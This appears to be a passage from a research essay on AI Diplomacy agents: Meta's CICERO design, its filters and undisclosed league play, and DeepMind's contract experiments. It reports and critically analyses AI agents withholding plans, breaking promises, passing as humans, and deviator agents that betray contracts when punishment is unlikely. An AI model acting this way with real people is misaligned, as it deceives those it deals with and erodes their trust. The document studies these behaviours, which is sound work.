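To check the labels, the team marked 194 messages by hand with the orders they referred to and counted how often the predicted orders included the marked ones. With the simplest version of the intent model, they did for 77 per cent of messages. Starting from a network already trained on Diplomacy conversations raised the figure to 87 per cent, adding the two invented confirmations raised it to 93, and removing the probable lies raised it to 97. The test is small, so the last gain amounts to about eight messages. The 77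 per cent baseline was also a prediction from the conversation, and there is no published figure for labels taken from the orders players actually gave. The test is also weighted toward messages that refer to definite orders, such as a request to move an army from Munich to Burgundy, while much Diplomacy talk is vaguer.

### Did the intents improve the messages?

Two expert players rated unfiltered messages from three versions of the language model in 126 situations, without knowing which version had produced each message. But both players had co-written the article, and they had picked the situations because they found them interesting.

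| What the model received | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | Notably high quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.9% | 76.2% | 20.6% |
| Conversation and board | 84.1% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| Conversation, board and intent | 87.3% | 92.9% | 37.3% |

Describing the board to the model accounted for most of the improvement in how consistent its messages were with the board. The intents mattered more for consistency with the plan, where they reduced the number of inconsistent messages from 21 to 9. A message that mentions no moves can hardly contradict the plan, which helps explain why even a model with no access to the plan was consistent with it 83 per cent of the time.

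It is much less clear that intents helped CICERO win. Brown and colleagues ran simulated games in which one agent played six imitation agents, which copy human moves and messages without planning. CICERO scored 32.0 per cent, while a version with neither intents nor filters scored 35.5 per cent. The researchers attribute this result to the test, because imitation agents become friendlier towards anyone who sends them many friendly messages, regardless of content, and an agent without filters sends more.

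A test with people would have been better, but Meta did not run one. Emily Dinan, one of CICERO's designers, explained in December 2022 through the team's Reddit account, MetaAI_Official, that people would probably find an agent without intents frustrating, refuse to work with it and soon identify it as a machine. Later research gives some reason to doubt how much the talk mattered. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) found that CICERO won just as well after losing some of its ability to communicate. Jonathan May, quoted in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), goes further, calling what CICERO says over a game "garbage" that does not reflect what it is doing. The ratings make that hard to accept for a single message and the plan behind it, but they do not measure whether CICERO keeps to a plan until the end of the turn.

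### Planning when conversations are private

An agent that predicts orders purely by imitating people is easy to trick. In an example from Brown and colleagues, the imitation network puts the probability that England will convoy an army to Norway, a natural move in the position, at about 94 per cent. Russia then thanks England for agreeing to convoy the army to Belgium, although England has not agreed to this, and the network now gives Belgium a probability of 85 per cent. In human games, people rarely send such thanks unless there has been an agreement, so the network treats the thanks as a sign of one. Meta AI's *CICERO* (2022) describes the same weakness and notes that such an agent might leave Paris undefended because somebody thanked it for agreeing to do so.

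CICERO addresses this with piKL, the algorithm from the no-press work that balances an action's value against its probability in human play. Those probabilities now depend on the conversation as well as the board. Russia's message still raises the probability of a convoy to Belgium, but the planner also estimates the convoy's value to England and lowers the probability again if it is a bad move.

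CICERO uses the same calculation to deal with other people's lies. It predicts what a sender will do based on what people usually do after a similar conversation and whether the sender would gain by doing something else. It therefore discounts a promise when the sender would gain by breaking it, but it never estimates whether a particular message is false and has no separate estimate of how trustworthy the sender is. Like Diplodocus, it allows for different kinds of people by varying λ, the weight on human habit. CICERO uses six values of λ, from 0.001 to 0.3.

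The planner considers only 35 sets of orders for each player. Some come from the imitation network and others from a policy learned in self-play without messages. The self-play policy adds strong moves that people might overlook.

In no-press Diplomacy, Meta's agents could run piKL for all seven players at once. This does not work when players talk in private. If CICERO, playing Italy, tells Austria that it will move to Venice, a joint calculation would let France respond to a plan France has never heard. CICERO also can't see what other players tell each other, so if Germany and France agree on a supported attack, it can't tell whether the target is the Ruhr or Munich.

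CICERO handles the first problem by running piKL separately with each of the other six players. Each run takes 256 iterations and uses only CICERO's conversation with that player. The self-play policy supplies the moves of the remaining five.

This gives six separate predictions, which leaves the second problem. Suppose the planner thinks Germany is equally likely to support an attack on the Ruhr or on Munich, and France is equally likely to attack either one. Treated as independent, their orders would match only half the time, although two allies who had talked would almost always match. CICERO corrects for this by drawing 1,000 combinations of everyone's orders and giving each a weight:

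weight = probability of the combination under the joint self-play policy / product of the players' separate probabilities under that policy

If the two allies always choose matching actions under the self-play policy, each matching pair has a probability of 0.5 under the joint policy and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if the players act separately, so its weight is 2. Mismatched pairs get a weight of 0. CICERO's plans allow for the likelihood that Germany and France agreed on something, though it doesn't learn what they agreed.

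Finally, CICERO chooses its own orders, a, to maximize

expected value of a + 0.003 × log τ(a)

where τ(a) is the probability that a person in its position would choose a after the same conversations. The expected value is CICERO's predicted share of the final score, between 0 and 1. The weight of 0.003 makes the second term little more than a tiebreaker. If one action is ten times as likely as another in human play, it gets an advantage of 0.003 × log 10, or about 0.007.

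The values come from a network trained by self-play, again with a penalty for departing from human habits. The players exchanged no messages in this training, because simulating the conversations would have taken too much computation. Instead, Meta anchored all seven players to a joint human policy, in which different players' moves are correlated as they are when people have talked. The network thus estimates what a position is worth among people who coordinate in the usual way. This seems to have helped, since CICERO scored 32.0 per cent against six imitation agents with this network and 25.8 per cent with one trained only on human games. However, the self-play network's input consists of the board and recent orders, without any of the players' messages.

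### Choosing whom to write to and what to propose

CICERO uses another network to decide whether to write to a player. In the human games, the top 5 per cent of players sent almost 2.5 times as many messages per turn as the average, so imitating average behavior would have left CICERO too quiet. The team therefore added rules that make CICERO try to write to everyone each turn in the first two game years. After that, it tries to write to a player whenever its plan involves supporting that player, receiving their support or attacking a common opponent with them.

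The intent behind a message has parts for the sender, the recipient and later turns, and CICERO fills in each part differently. For its own units, it uses the action it currently plans to play. Bakhtin and colleagues write that this choice maximizes CICERO's honesty and ability to coordinate, but can reveal its plans to an enemy. The language model can also handle hostile plans poorly, because people planning an attack rarely tell the victim, so the training data contains few honest messages to imitate.

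To choose an action to propose to the recipient, CICERO first lists those the recipient might accept. Each has to be at least a tenth as likely as the most likely action, both in the planner's prediction and in a model of what people would talk about at that point. The planner's prediction already favors moves that benefit the recipient, so proposals that would clearly hurt that player tend to be excluded. CICERO then picks the action on the list that benefits it most. This bears on the 2020 agenda's idea of communication that helps both sides. CICERO's proposals often have to offer the recipient something, because the recipient is otherwise unlikely to accept, but the final choice gives no weight to the recipient's benefit.

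To save time, CICERO fills in the orders for later turns with a model that imitates what people in that situation tend to propose, instead of using its planner. Brown and colleagues reason that the future position is too uncertain for careful planning to be worth much. So when CICERO offers support for next spring, it hasn't calculated whether that support would be a good idea, and the planner starts afresh when spring comes.

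CICERO played games with five-minute negotiation periods, and it took 10 to 30 seconds to produce a message. The team therefore gave each of CICERO's six conversations its own computer and used one more to update its orders. A new message from Germany did not interrupt the computer that was writing to England, because otherwise CICERO might never have finished a message. As a result, a message to England could be based on a plan that CICERO had already changed after hearing from Germany.

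### The filters

The language model made many mistakes, such as referring to moves that never happened or contradicting its own earlier messages, so CICERO checked every candidate message before sending it.

The largest filter detects nonsense, using 16 networks trained to tell real human messages from damaged ones. To damage a message, the team might swap Paris for Picardy, or hide half the words and let a weaker model guess them. They also made damaged examples aimed at known weaknesses, such as counting units and explaining reasons. A message fails if any network rates it above that network's threshold. On 362 messages that experts had labeled, the filter caught 83 per cent of the nonsense. But it was imprecise, and in games with people it rejected 53 per cent of the language model's messages.

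A second filter checks whether a message matches the plan. It estimates the probability of CICERO's planned orders from the conversation so far, with and without the new message. A message that points away from the plan should make the planned orders harder to predict, so CICERO does not send any message that lowers the probability by more than 0.005. The filter caught 65 per cent of contradictions but also blocked 24 per cent of other messages. The 65 per cent is a rough figure because experts had found only 20 contradictions in 1,013 messages from an early version of CICERO, which would mean the filter caught 13. The filter checks messages only against CICERO's own orders for the current turn.

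The value filter differs because it can block a message for being true. For each of eight candidate messages, CICERO predicts how the recipient would play after reading it and calculates the expected score of its own planned orders in that case. If the best and worst messages differ by at least 0.007 in expected score, or by a factor of at least 1.1, CICERO discards the worst three and chooses among the others at random. The team set these thresholds so that the filter would act about 15 per cent of the time. When experts compared discarded messages with accepted ones and had a preference, they chose the accepted one 62 per cent of the time.

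If CICERO were England and planned to take Brest, a message mentioning Brest would probably make France defend it, so the message would score badly and the value filter would tend to discard it. CICERO might then send a comment about Germany, or nothing. The design favors messages that leave France unprepared, but it does not have CICERO invent a false plan to draw the French army away.

Simpler rules blocked insults, exact repeats, strings of very short messages and about 100 words and phrases such as "timezone" and "previous game". These words and phrases had to be blocked because the language model had learned from human players to chat about their lives and past games, which did not exist for CICERO. Intents don't prevent this because they contain only orders, so they don't constrain what the language model writes about anything else.

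### What happens to a promise

*Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes Mike Lewis, one of CICERO's designers, describing it as "designed to never intentionally backstab". This is accurate in the narrow sense that CICERO doesn't choose a false plan and present it as its own. When it writes about its moves this turn, the language model receives the real plan and has learned to describe it. The message may still describe the plan wrongly, as in the nine inconsistent messages that the experts found, or leave out what the recipient would most like to know. Even if the message is complete and correct, CICERO may change its plan a minute later.

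In the Burgundy example, suppose that CICERO is England, plans to support the French attack, and truthfully tells France so. France replies that the Paris army will go to Burgundy, which makes it more likely that Brest will be empty. CICERO plans again and finds that moving to Brest has become more valuable. If a person would, after this conversation, give the support with a probability of 60 per cent and move to Brest with a probability of 2 per cent, the second term in CICERO's choice favors the support by 0.003 × log 30, or about 0.01. CICERO therefore breaks its promise if moving to Brest is worth more than about one point out of 100 above the value of giving the support.

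CICERO does not need to lie at any stage. After its plan changes, it makes a new intent for any further message to France, and the value filter tends to remove messages that would reveal the move. Nothing in the design makes CICERO tell France about the change.

CICERO also keeps no list of what it has promised. Earlier messages remain in its networks' input only as ordinary text, and according to Dinan, that input usually covers just a few turns of conversation. While a promise is still in the text, it affects CICERO's orders through the term with the weight of 0.003. That term measures what people tend to do after such a conversation, and people sometimes break their word. So CICERO's statements of intention are sincere in the sense that they match its current plan, but CICERO is not committed to them in the 2020 agenda's sense.

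Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that CICERO considers dialogue only through its effect on the current turn and does not model how a message might change a relationship over the rest of the game. Its value network takes recent orders as input, so it can respond to an attack on a neighbor, and it may have learned to predict retaliation if human players tend to retaliate. But the same orders produce the same value whether or not CICERO had promised the neighbor peace. Bakhtin and colleagues add that intents are too limited to control how CICERO asks questions, explains its actions or reveals information for strategic reasons.

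Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy champion who worked on the project, is more positive about what honesty achieved. In Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*, he says the project found that CICERO performed better when it did not lie, even when it openly told players that it was attacking them. He may well be right about good Diplomacy play, but the published experiments include no match between an honest CICERO and a lying one. He also says that CICERO learned on its own not to volunteer information, whereas the supplement describes a filter built to stop it from giving away damaging plans.

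*Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes a different explanation from Adam Lerer, another of the designers. He wrote that one reason the team abandoned deception was that CICERO "wasn't very good at reasoning about the long-term cost of lying". An agent that can't estimate how much a lie will hurt it later may lie too often, so telling it to describe its real plan is a sensible workaround. But an agent would also need that estimate to judge when a promise is worth keeping despite a short-term loss. CICERO's designers had it describe its current plan, but whether it then kept its word depended almost entirely on the value of the next position.

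## Autumn 2022: forty games against people who were not told

From 19 August to 13 October 2022, Meta entered CICERO in an online league on webDiplomacy.net without telling the other players it was a machine. CICERO played 40 games against 82 people. It averaged 25.8 per cent of the points, and its opponents averaged 12.4 per cent. Bakhtin and colleagues base their claim of human-level play on these games.

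The league played "blitz" Diplomacy, with five minutes of negotiation per turn, so a game could finish within two hours. Players could not see each other's usernames. CICERO sent 5,277 messages, or about 132 per game. Games stopped at the end of 1908, and players could talk only on spring and fall turns, so a game had at most 16 rounds of negotiation. CICERO therefore sent only about eight messages a round, to as many as six people.

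CICERO finished in the top 10 per cent of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants, held within the league. Each participant could play up to six games, and only their best three counted. This rule favors participants who play more games, because they can discard their worst results, and only six of the 21 played at least five.

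### What a score of 25.8 per cent means

A player who reached 18 supply centers took all the points. If nobody had 18 by the end of 1908, the sum-of-squares rule divided the points in proportion to each player's squared center count. In this example the squares add up to 300:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Centers** | 12 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
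| **Squared** | 144 | 100 | 36 | 16 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | 48% | 33.3% | 12% | 5.3% | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |

The leader has 35 per cent of the centers but 48 per cent of the points. Suppose the top two players are allies and the leader takes one center from the other on the final turn. The squares of their center counts become 169 and 81, and the total for all players becomes 306. The leader's score rises to 55.2 per cent and the ally's falls to 26.5 per cent. The ally has no later turn in which to retaliate. Unlike Meta's no-press tournament, the league had a fixed final year, so players could plan for this.

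The scores in each game add up to 100 per cent, so CICERO's average of 25.8 per cent means that its six opponents averaged about 12.4 per cent. The claim that CICERO scored more than double its opponents' average therefore adds no information to the 25.8 per cent figure. Any player who averages more than 25 per cent scores more than double the average of the other six. An equal share among seven players is 14.3 per cent, and CICERO scored about 1.8 times that.

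This is still a strong result, and probably not luck. The league scores were published without a margin of error, but Diplodocus's average over 50 no-press games had a standard error of about 4 points. If CICERO's results varied as much from game to game, its standard error over 40 games would be about 4.5 points, and its score would be about two and a half standard errors above an equal share.

*Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) lists the average score of every participant. CICERO came tenth of 83. Six of the nine people above it had played only one game, so it makes sense to leave out everyone who played only once, and CICERO then ranks fourth of 46. One person averaged 35 per cent over 11 games, well above CICERO's average, but 11 games are too few to show that this person was the better player. Fourteen people scored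 nothing, 13 of them in their only game.

The ranking also depends on who entered. Specialist-Regret241, a Reddit user who claimed to have finished ahead of CICERO twice and behind it once, thought the players varied widely in skill and none was at the top of the game, and called the format a "very new very niche variant". CICERO was clearly better than most people in this league, but it did not face the best players or play at the game's usual pace.

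### How much the conversation contributed

Meta did not enter a silent version of CICERO in the league, so the scores do not show how much of its success came from negotiation and how much from tactics. It tested silent versions only in simulation, where the effect of messages depended heavily on the opponents. Against six imitation agents, which reward frequent messages whatever they contain, CICERO scored 32.0 per cent with its usual number of messages, 13.7 with none and 50.4 with about four times as many. Against six copies of CICERO, a version that neither sent messages nor used the ones it received scored 10.5 per cent, compared with an equal share of 14.3. Sending four times as many messages raised the score only to 15.7 per cent, which is within the margin of error. These simulations do not show how much CICERO's messages helped it against people, who may respond to messages more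 selectively than imitation agents do.

The league games provide some more direct evidence. Brown and colleagues counted 2.6 times per game when support between CICERO and another player matched the move actually played. The orders CICERO would have given at the start of each turn, before anyone had talked, would have produced 2.1 matches per game. Orders from Diplodocus, which ignores messages, would have produced 1.6. The human players in the same games averaged 3.5.

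Conversation therefore seems to have helped CICERO coordinate with people, although people coordinated better with each other. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit somewhat, because it tests the alternative orders against moves that people chose after talking to CICERO. They might have moved differently if CICERO had told them about another plan. The comparison also doesn't show how many points an extra half a match per game was worth, or whether the other player gained from it.

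The league trial also did not measure honesty or persuasion. Meta did not report how often CICERO's orders matched what it had promised, or how often a message led someone to change their plans. In 2023 and 2024, researchers used transcripts of CICERO's games to examine how often it kept its promises.

The short negotiation periods may have helped CICERO. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, writing in Communications of the ACM three days after Meta's announcement, argued that blitz games favor computers because they presumably involve less negotiation, and that people might still dominate in longer games. A person also has to divide five minutes among six conversations, while Meta ran each of CICERO's conversations on its own computer. CICERO sometimes contradicted itself or made poor suggestions, but Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that players did not find this suspicious because they were in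 a hurry and people make similar mistakes. They expect formats with longer negotiations to be harder.

### Why Meta did not tell the players

The webDiplomacy site notifies its users that it takes part in AI research and that some game modes let them play against AI agents, but Meta did not tell the league's players that CICERO was in their games. No in-game message suggested that a player thought they were playing with an AI. One player wondered in a chat after a game whether one of CICERO's accounts was a bot, but the other players in the league did not find out.

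Brown and colleagues say they did not tell the players because they wanted to see whether CICERO could pass as a person, and because they thought disclosure would make a fair evaluation harder. They expected that players who knew would try to identify the agent and would then be biased towards or against working with it. After the experiments, Meta told all the participants about CICERO, asked for consent from those willing to have their conversations published, and gave them a way to contact the researchers. In the team's question-and-answer session on Reddit that December, Andrew Goff wrote that they had picked "the most honest approach we could when dealing with the community" (MetaAI_Official).

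There is some evidence for the worry about bias. In an earlier no-press experiment, several players commented that they had tried to identify the agent so they could attack it. If that had happened in the league, CICERO's score would have depended partly on how well it avoided being identified. But a test of cooperation should also measure whether people will work with a known machine. The league measured whether people would cooperate with CICERO when they took it for a human stranger. They could not decide whether to trust a machine, or whether to negotiate with one at all.

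The players also could not learn from experience with CICERO. Of the 82 people, 45 played with it more than once, and two did so 11 times. A human player who kept betraying allies would normally get a reputation for it, but these people never knew that they had met CICERO before. Each game could test only the trust that people build within two hours, so the games provided limited evidence of whether people can tell when to believe CICERO.

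Meta could have told players that one of the seven was an AI without revealing which, as it did in its no-press tournament, or run some games with full disclosure and some without. The 2020 agenda had suggested a norm that machines should identify themselves as machines. Brown and colleagues themselves cite rules requiring bots in commerce and politics to disclose that they are bots as one safeguard against manipulation. Jonathan Gratch, who studies negotiation agents at the University of Southern California, was quoted in *Science*'s news story about CICERO, reposted as USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *AI learns the art of Diplomacy* (2022). He does not think manipulation is always bad, but he wants people to know that they are dealing with an AI and that it will not lie to them, and ideally to consent.

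### What Meta claimed

Meta AI announced CICERO on 22 November 2022 as a breakthrough towards AI that can negotiate, persuade and work with people. It wrote that players "often favored working with CICERO over other human participants". The league did not measure whom people preferred to work with, and the closest published figures, for matched support, suggest the opposite. Yann LeCun, the company's chief AI scientist, called such an agent "a true breakthrough for cooperative AI" in Meta AI's *AI at Meta presents Cicero*. Meta hoped that similar agents might teach people new skills, negotiate on their behalf and take part in the metaverse, the virtual world it was then building.

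Meta's claims about CICERO's honesty differ in strength. Bakhtin and colleagues write that they reached human-level performance by controlling CICERO's dialogue so that it was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". This describes CICERO's design, and they give no rate of kept or broken promises. Mike Lewis made the stronger claim in a tweet, that CICERO was "designed to never intentionally backstab". Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy* quotes the tweet together with his qualification that "sometimes it changes its mind...". In the December session, MetaAI_Official likewise said that CICERO doesn't always follow through on what it has discussed but does not intentionally lie to mislead opponents.

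The qualification matters because a change of plan can hurt an ally as much as a lie. In the forum discussion *Meta AI announces Cicero*, one reader objected that "largely honest" did not mean CICERO was honest, since it could change its plans. *We Need To Talk About Cicero*, a later essay, takes Lewis's tweet to imply that CICERO could not deliberately deceive anyone.

### How the press and other researchers took it

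No one had measured how often CICERO broke its promises, and journalists and academics gave conflicting accounts of its honesty. In The Conversation's *An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh wrote that CICERO "always plays straight" and, unlike human players, doesn't renege on deals. That is wrong, because CICERO can drop a plan at any time before the deadline. Popular Science took the opposite view in its headline, *Meta's new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world*, and The Washington Post's *Meta's new AI is skilled at a ruthless, power-seeking game* (2022) listed "trickery" among CICERO's skills. *Science*'s news story reported that CICERO had learned on its own to balance deception and honesty, although Meta had designed it to describe its real plans.

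Some reports also exaggerated the score. According to The Washington Post, CICERO won more often than not. An outright win scores 100 per cent, so with an average of 25.8 per cent over 40 games, CICERO could have won at most ten of them outright.

Researchers outside Meta were mostly impressed. Yoram Bachrach of DeepMind, who had co-written the 2020 agenda, called the results "spectacular" and said Diplomacy was an exceptional environment for studying cooperative AI. Zhou Yu, who works on dialogue systems at Columbia University, found it exciting that agents could match people in a game of language and negotiation, but noted that CICERO sometimes wrote non sequiturs. Noam Brown, one of CICERO's designers, told *Science* that when he started the project in 2019 he had expected it to take a decade.

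Gratch also called the work important, but he doubted that the dialogue had contributed much to CICERO's success. Experts had rated about 10 per cent of its messages as inconsistent with the board or its plan, which suggested to him that it was "saying a lot of crap". The experts rated messages before filtering, so those CICERO sent in the league were probably better. His doubt about the dialogue's contribution was still reasonable, because Meta had no league games without messages for comparison. Goff attributed CICERO's strength partly to its temperament. Screenshot's *Meta's new AI can deceive and beat humans* quotes him as saying that many people soften their approach or start to seek revenge, and that CICERO never does.

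Marcus and Davis found the results "genuinely impressive" but doubted that much of CICERO would carry over to other tasks, because its designers had built many of its parts by hand for this one game. They guessed that to handle a different map, Meta would have to retrain it almost from scratch, and would first need people to play another 125,000 games. Other critics asked whether Meta should have built it at all. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* lists concerns about strategic ability, deception and the culture of AI companies. These concerns became part of a longer argument over whether to call such work cooperative.

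CICERO's messages about its own moves usually follow its current plan, so a player who knew this could ask about the plan just before each deadline and prepare for the answer. Nobody in the league knew to try this, and researchers did not publish games in which players knew about the bot until 2024. Walsh thought players could easily take advantage of CICERO for a different reason, once they knew it would never betray them, but they would be wrong to count on that.

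## December 2022: DeepMind's experiments with binding agreements and punishment

Two weeks after Meta announced CICERO, a DeepMind team published *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022), a study of what makes players keep their agreements in Diplomacy. Three of the eight researchers, Yoram Bachrach, Thore Graepel and Kevin McKee, had co-written the 2020 agenda. The team gave agents a way to sign contracts about their next orders, then let some of them break the contracts and counted who won. The agents exchanged formal proposals instead of sentences and played only against other programs, so the team could run 10,000 games or more for each comparison.

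Earlier Diplomacy programs had also made binding deals. *Agent Madoff* (2019) describes a program for BANDANA, a software framework in which players commit to particular orders and cannot break a deal. DeepMind began with the same guarantee, then removed it and tested what could replace it.

### How the agents make contracts

DeepMind built its agents from the no-press agents in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*. Each has a policy network that suggests orders and a value network that estimates every player's chance of winning from a given position. Kramár and colleagues left both networks unchanged and added a negotiation procedure.

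A contract lasts one turn and lists the orders that each of two players may give. For example, it might forbid one player to move from the Ruhr to Burgundy and require the other to move from Brest to Gascony. When contracts are binding, the program sets the probability of every forbidden order to zero and scales up the rest, so the agent cannot break the contract.

Under Mutual Proposal, the simpler of two procedures, the only contract is a one-turn peace treaty. Under the treaty, neither player may move into a region the other occupies, enter or hold a supply center the other owns, or help anyone else do so. The treaty takes effect if both players propose it.

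An agent decides whether to propose a peace treaty by simulating the turn. It draws many samples of what all seven players might do without the treaty and averages its chance of winning in the resulting positions. It then redraws only the orders that the treaty would forbid in those same samples and averages again. If the treaty raises the average, the agent proposes it. Keeping all the other orders the same makes the comparison less sensitive to luck.

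Under the other procedure, Propose-Choose, a contract fixes every order both players will give. Each agent offers one contract to each of the others, then picks one of the contracts it has made or received. A contract takes effect only if both parties pick it, although an agent can indicate that it would accept either its own offer or its partner's. Greedy offers tend to fail because the recipient can pick another player's offer instead.

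To find a good offer, the agent samples possible orders for both players, keeps the most promising, and scores every combination:

score = (gain in my chance of winning) × (gain in my partner's chance of winning)

This is the Nash bargaining solution from game theory, which picks the deal with the highest product of gains. Suppose England and France would each have a 10 per cent chance of winning without a deal, and England is considering three offers:

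| | England's chance | France's chance | Score | Score if France can get 12% elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Favors England** | 16% | 11% | 6 × 1 = 6 | 0 |
| **Even** | 13% | 13% | 3 × 3 = 9 | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| **Favors France** | 12% | 14% | 2 × 4 = 8 | 2 × 2 = 4 |

England offers the even deal, although the first one has the largest total gain. The last column shows the case where France could reach 12 per cent through a deal with Italy. France's gains then count from 12 instead of 10, so England does best to offer the deal that favors France. The agents estimate these alternatives by simulating negotiations between every pair of players over several rounds.

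### What binding contracts were worth

Kramár and colleagues put one to six negotiating agents in games with silent agents that had the same networks. Negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often as silent agents under Propose-Choose and up to 1.56 times as often under Mutual Proposal. Their advantage grew with the number of negotiators. The gap between the procedures may come partly from the use of a peace treaty under Mutual Proposal, where a different contract might have worked better.

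The 2.49 figure makes contracts look more valuable to the negotiators than they were. Since the advantage grew with the number of negotiators, it should come from games with six negotiators and one silent agent. If every game has one winner, each negotiator then wins about 15.6 per cent of games and the silent agent 6.3 per cent. An equal share is 14.3 per cent, so the silent agent loses eight percentage points, which are split among the six negotiators at a little over one point each.

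### Agents that break their agreements

Kramár and colleagues then replaced some negotiators with agents that sign the same contracts but can break them. One of these, the Simple Deviator, chooses its orders as if it had never signed anything. It may keep a contract by chance, and it doesn't use its partner's promise when planning. It still won significantly more often than the honest negotiators, who limited their orders to those their contracts allowed.

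The Conditional Deviator breaks a contract whenever doing so gives it even a slightly better next position. To decide, it assumes its partner will keep the agreement and compares the best orders it can find with the best orders the contract allows. In the Burgundy example, it would sign a contract to support the French attack, predict that the Paris army will leave, and take Brest. Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as honest negotiators.

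The Conditional Deviator judges the next position with a value network trained on games without contracts, so it doesn't consider how its partner will react later if it breaks one. This did not hurt its results at first, because honest negotiators never responded to a broken contract.

### Refusing deals and punishing

The researchers next built two kinds of agent that do respond. Both negotiate honestly until a partner breaks a contract with them. A Binary Negotiator then makes no more deals with that partner for the rest of the game. A Sanctioning Agent attacks, or as Bachrach and Kramár (2022), in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, put it, becomes "an opponent with a grudge". From then on it chooses the orders that maximize

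own chance of winning − α × the deviator's chance of winning

The number α sets how much weight the agent gives to lowering the deviator's chance of winning. The experiments used α = 1, so the agent would accept a drop of one percentage point in its own chance of winning if that lowered the deviator's by more than one point.

Refusing further deals greatly reduced the Conditional Deviator's advantage and sometimes reversed it, but deviators could still have an advantage when few players did this. Punishment worked better. When Sanctioning Agents outnumbered deviators, a deviator won much less often than a Sanctioning Agent. In a game where everyone keeps their contracts, neither response weakens an agent's play, because the agents behave exactly like the original negotiators.

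### When the threat of punishment deters

Suppose England has agreed to support the French attack on Burgundy and is considering taking Brest instead. The following invented numbers give each side's chance of winning the game, in per cent:

| | England | France | Other five together |
|---|---|---|---|
| **England keeps the agreement** | 18 | 18 | 64 |
| **England takes Brest; France does not punish** | 23 | 12 | 65 |
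| **England takes Brest; France punishes** | 15 | 10 | 75 |

Taking Brest gains England 5 points if France does not punish, and punishment would lose England 8. If England thinks France will punish with probability *p*, taking Brest is worth 23 − 8*p* points, compared with 18 for not taking it. The threat therefore deters England if *p* is above 5/8, or 62.5 per cent. More generally, a threat deters when the probability of punishment times the damage it does is greater than the gain from cheating.

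But England has reason to doubt the threat, because once Brest has fallen, punishing England lowers France's own chance of winning from 12 to 10 per cent. A France that cares only about winning would not do it. A Sanctioning Agent with α = 1 scores 12 − 23 = −11 if it does not punish and 10 − 15 = −5 if it does, so it punishes. With these numbers, it would do so for any α above 1/4. Its programming commits it to a response that would otherwise be against its interests, which the 2020 agenda calls a conditional commitment.

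England also has to know about the threat and take it into account. Conditional Deviators do neither, so they keep breaking contracts and suffer for it. An agent that adjusts its behavior to its opponents is a better test of deterrence.

Near the end of the game, a player may break an agreement even when punishment is certain. Suppose England is close to 18 centers and has a 40 per cent chance of winning if it keeps its word, 55 per cent if it breaks its word and goes unpunished, and 50 per cent if it breaks its word and France punishes it. England still does better by breaking its word, because France is now too weak to take back more than a third of what England gains.

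### A deviator that waits

Kramár and colleagues tested this with the Learned Deviator, which keeps every contract until breaking one would improve its position by more than a set amount and the players who might retaliate are weaker than a set level. It then acts as a Conditional Deviator for the rest of the game. They tried a range of values for the two thresholds, playing one Learned Deviator against six Sanctioning Agents in over 40,000 games for each combination.

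The Learned Deviator measures the threat of retaliation as the lower of its strongest contract partner's chance of winning and the remaining players' combined chance. The second figure is used when one partner already dominates the others. Such a partner has good reason to attack the Learned Deviator anyway, so breaking the contract makes less difference.

| | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
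| **Contracts kept** | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| **Extra wins compared with a Sanctioning Agent** | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| **Average turn on which it broke a contract** | 82 | 93 |
| **Average length of those games, in turns** | 101 | 110 |
| **Share of those games it won** | 53.1% | 52.6% |

These results are for the most successful thresholds. An advantage of 1.7 per cent means that the deviator wins about 14.5 per cent of games, while each Sanctioning Agent wins 14.2 or 14.3 per cent. By a rough calculation, the standard error of such a comparison over 40,000 games is about 1.4 per cent, and choosing the best of many settings tends to exaggerate the result, so the true gain may be close to zero. Against honest negotiators that never retaliated, the cruder Conditional Deviator won at least twice as often as they did.

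The 99.8 per cent figure is weaker evidence of trustworthiness than it seems. Punishment made nearly all the agreements reliable, but the few breaches came when they could decide the game. Until it first breaks a contract, the Learned Deviator behaves exactly like an agent that never would, so its partners cannot use its record to tell the difference. It waits to cheat until the gain is worthwhile and its partner is least able to respond. Kramár and colleagues point out that human players sometimes do the same.

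### Who pays for the punishment

In the payoff table, when France punishes England, France loses 2 points, England loses 8, and the other five players gain all 10. Those five benefit from the punishment, but each would rather someone else carry it out. A Sanctioning Agent could also do better by quietly dropping its policy once a contract has been broken. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of Sanctioning Agents was only close to an equilibrium, because some could gain by breaking contracts or by no longer punishing. Bachrach and Kramár write that this could gradually erode cooperation, and that players may need to meet over many games or have a reputation system.

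A different kind of contract would compensate the victim. In *Get It in Writing* (2022), agents agree in advance to transfer rewards, and in one example a player who defects must give the other 1.5 units of reward. The victim then has a strong reason to want the contract enforced. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that changing agents' incentives this directly may not be feasible in practice. It isn't feasible in standard Diplomacy, where players have no points to transfer during the game and nobody can collect a fine.

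### How far the results carry over

The formal contracts list exactly which orders are permitted, and everyone sees the orders after the turn, so an agent always knows whether its partner has complied. A human player who writes "I'll help you in the west" has made a less definite promise. People also misunderstand each other or sincerely change their minds, and a Sanctioning Agent that can't recognise an honest mistake would punish it for the rest of the game.

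No people played against these agents. DeepMind first trained its networks on human games, but the later training, unlike that of Meta's piKL agents, did nothing to keep them close to human play. The agents might therefore wrongly predict which deals a person would accept or how a person would respond to betrayal.

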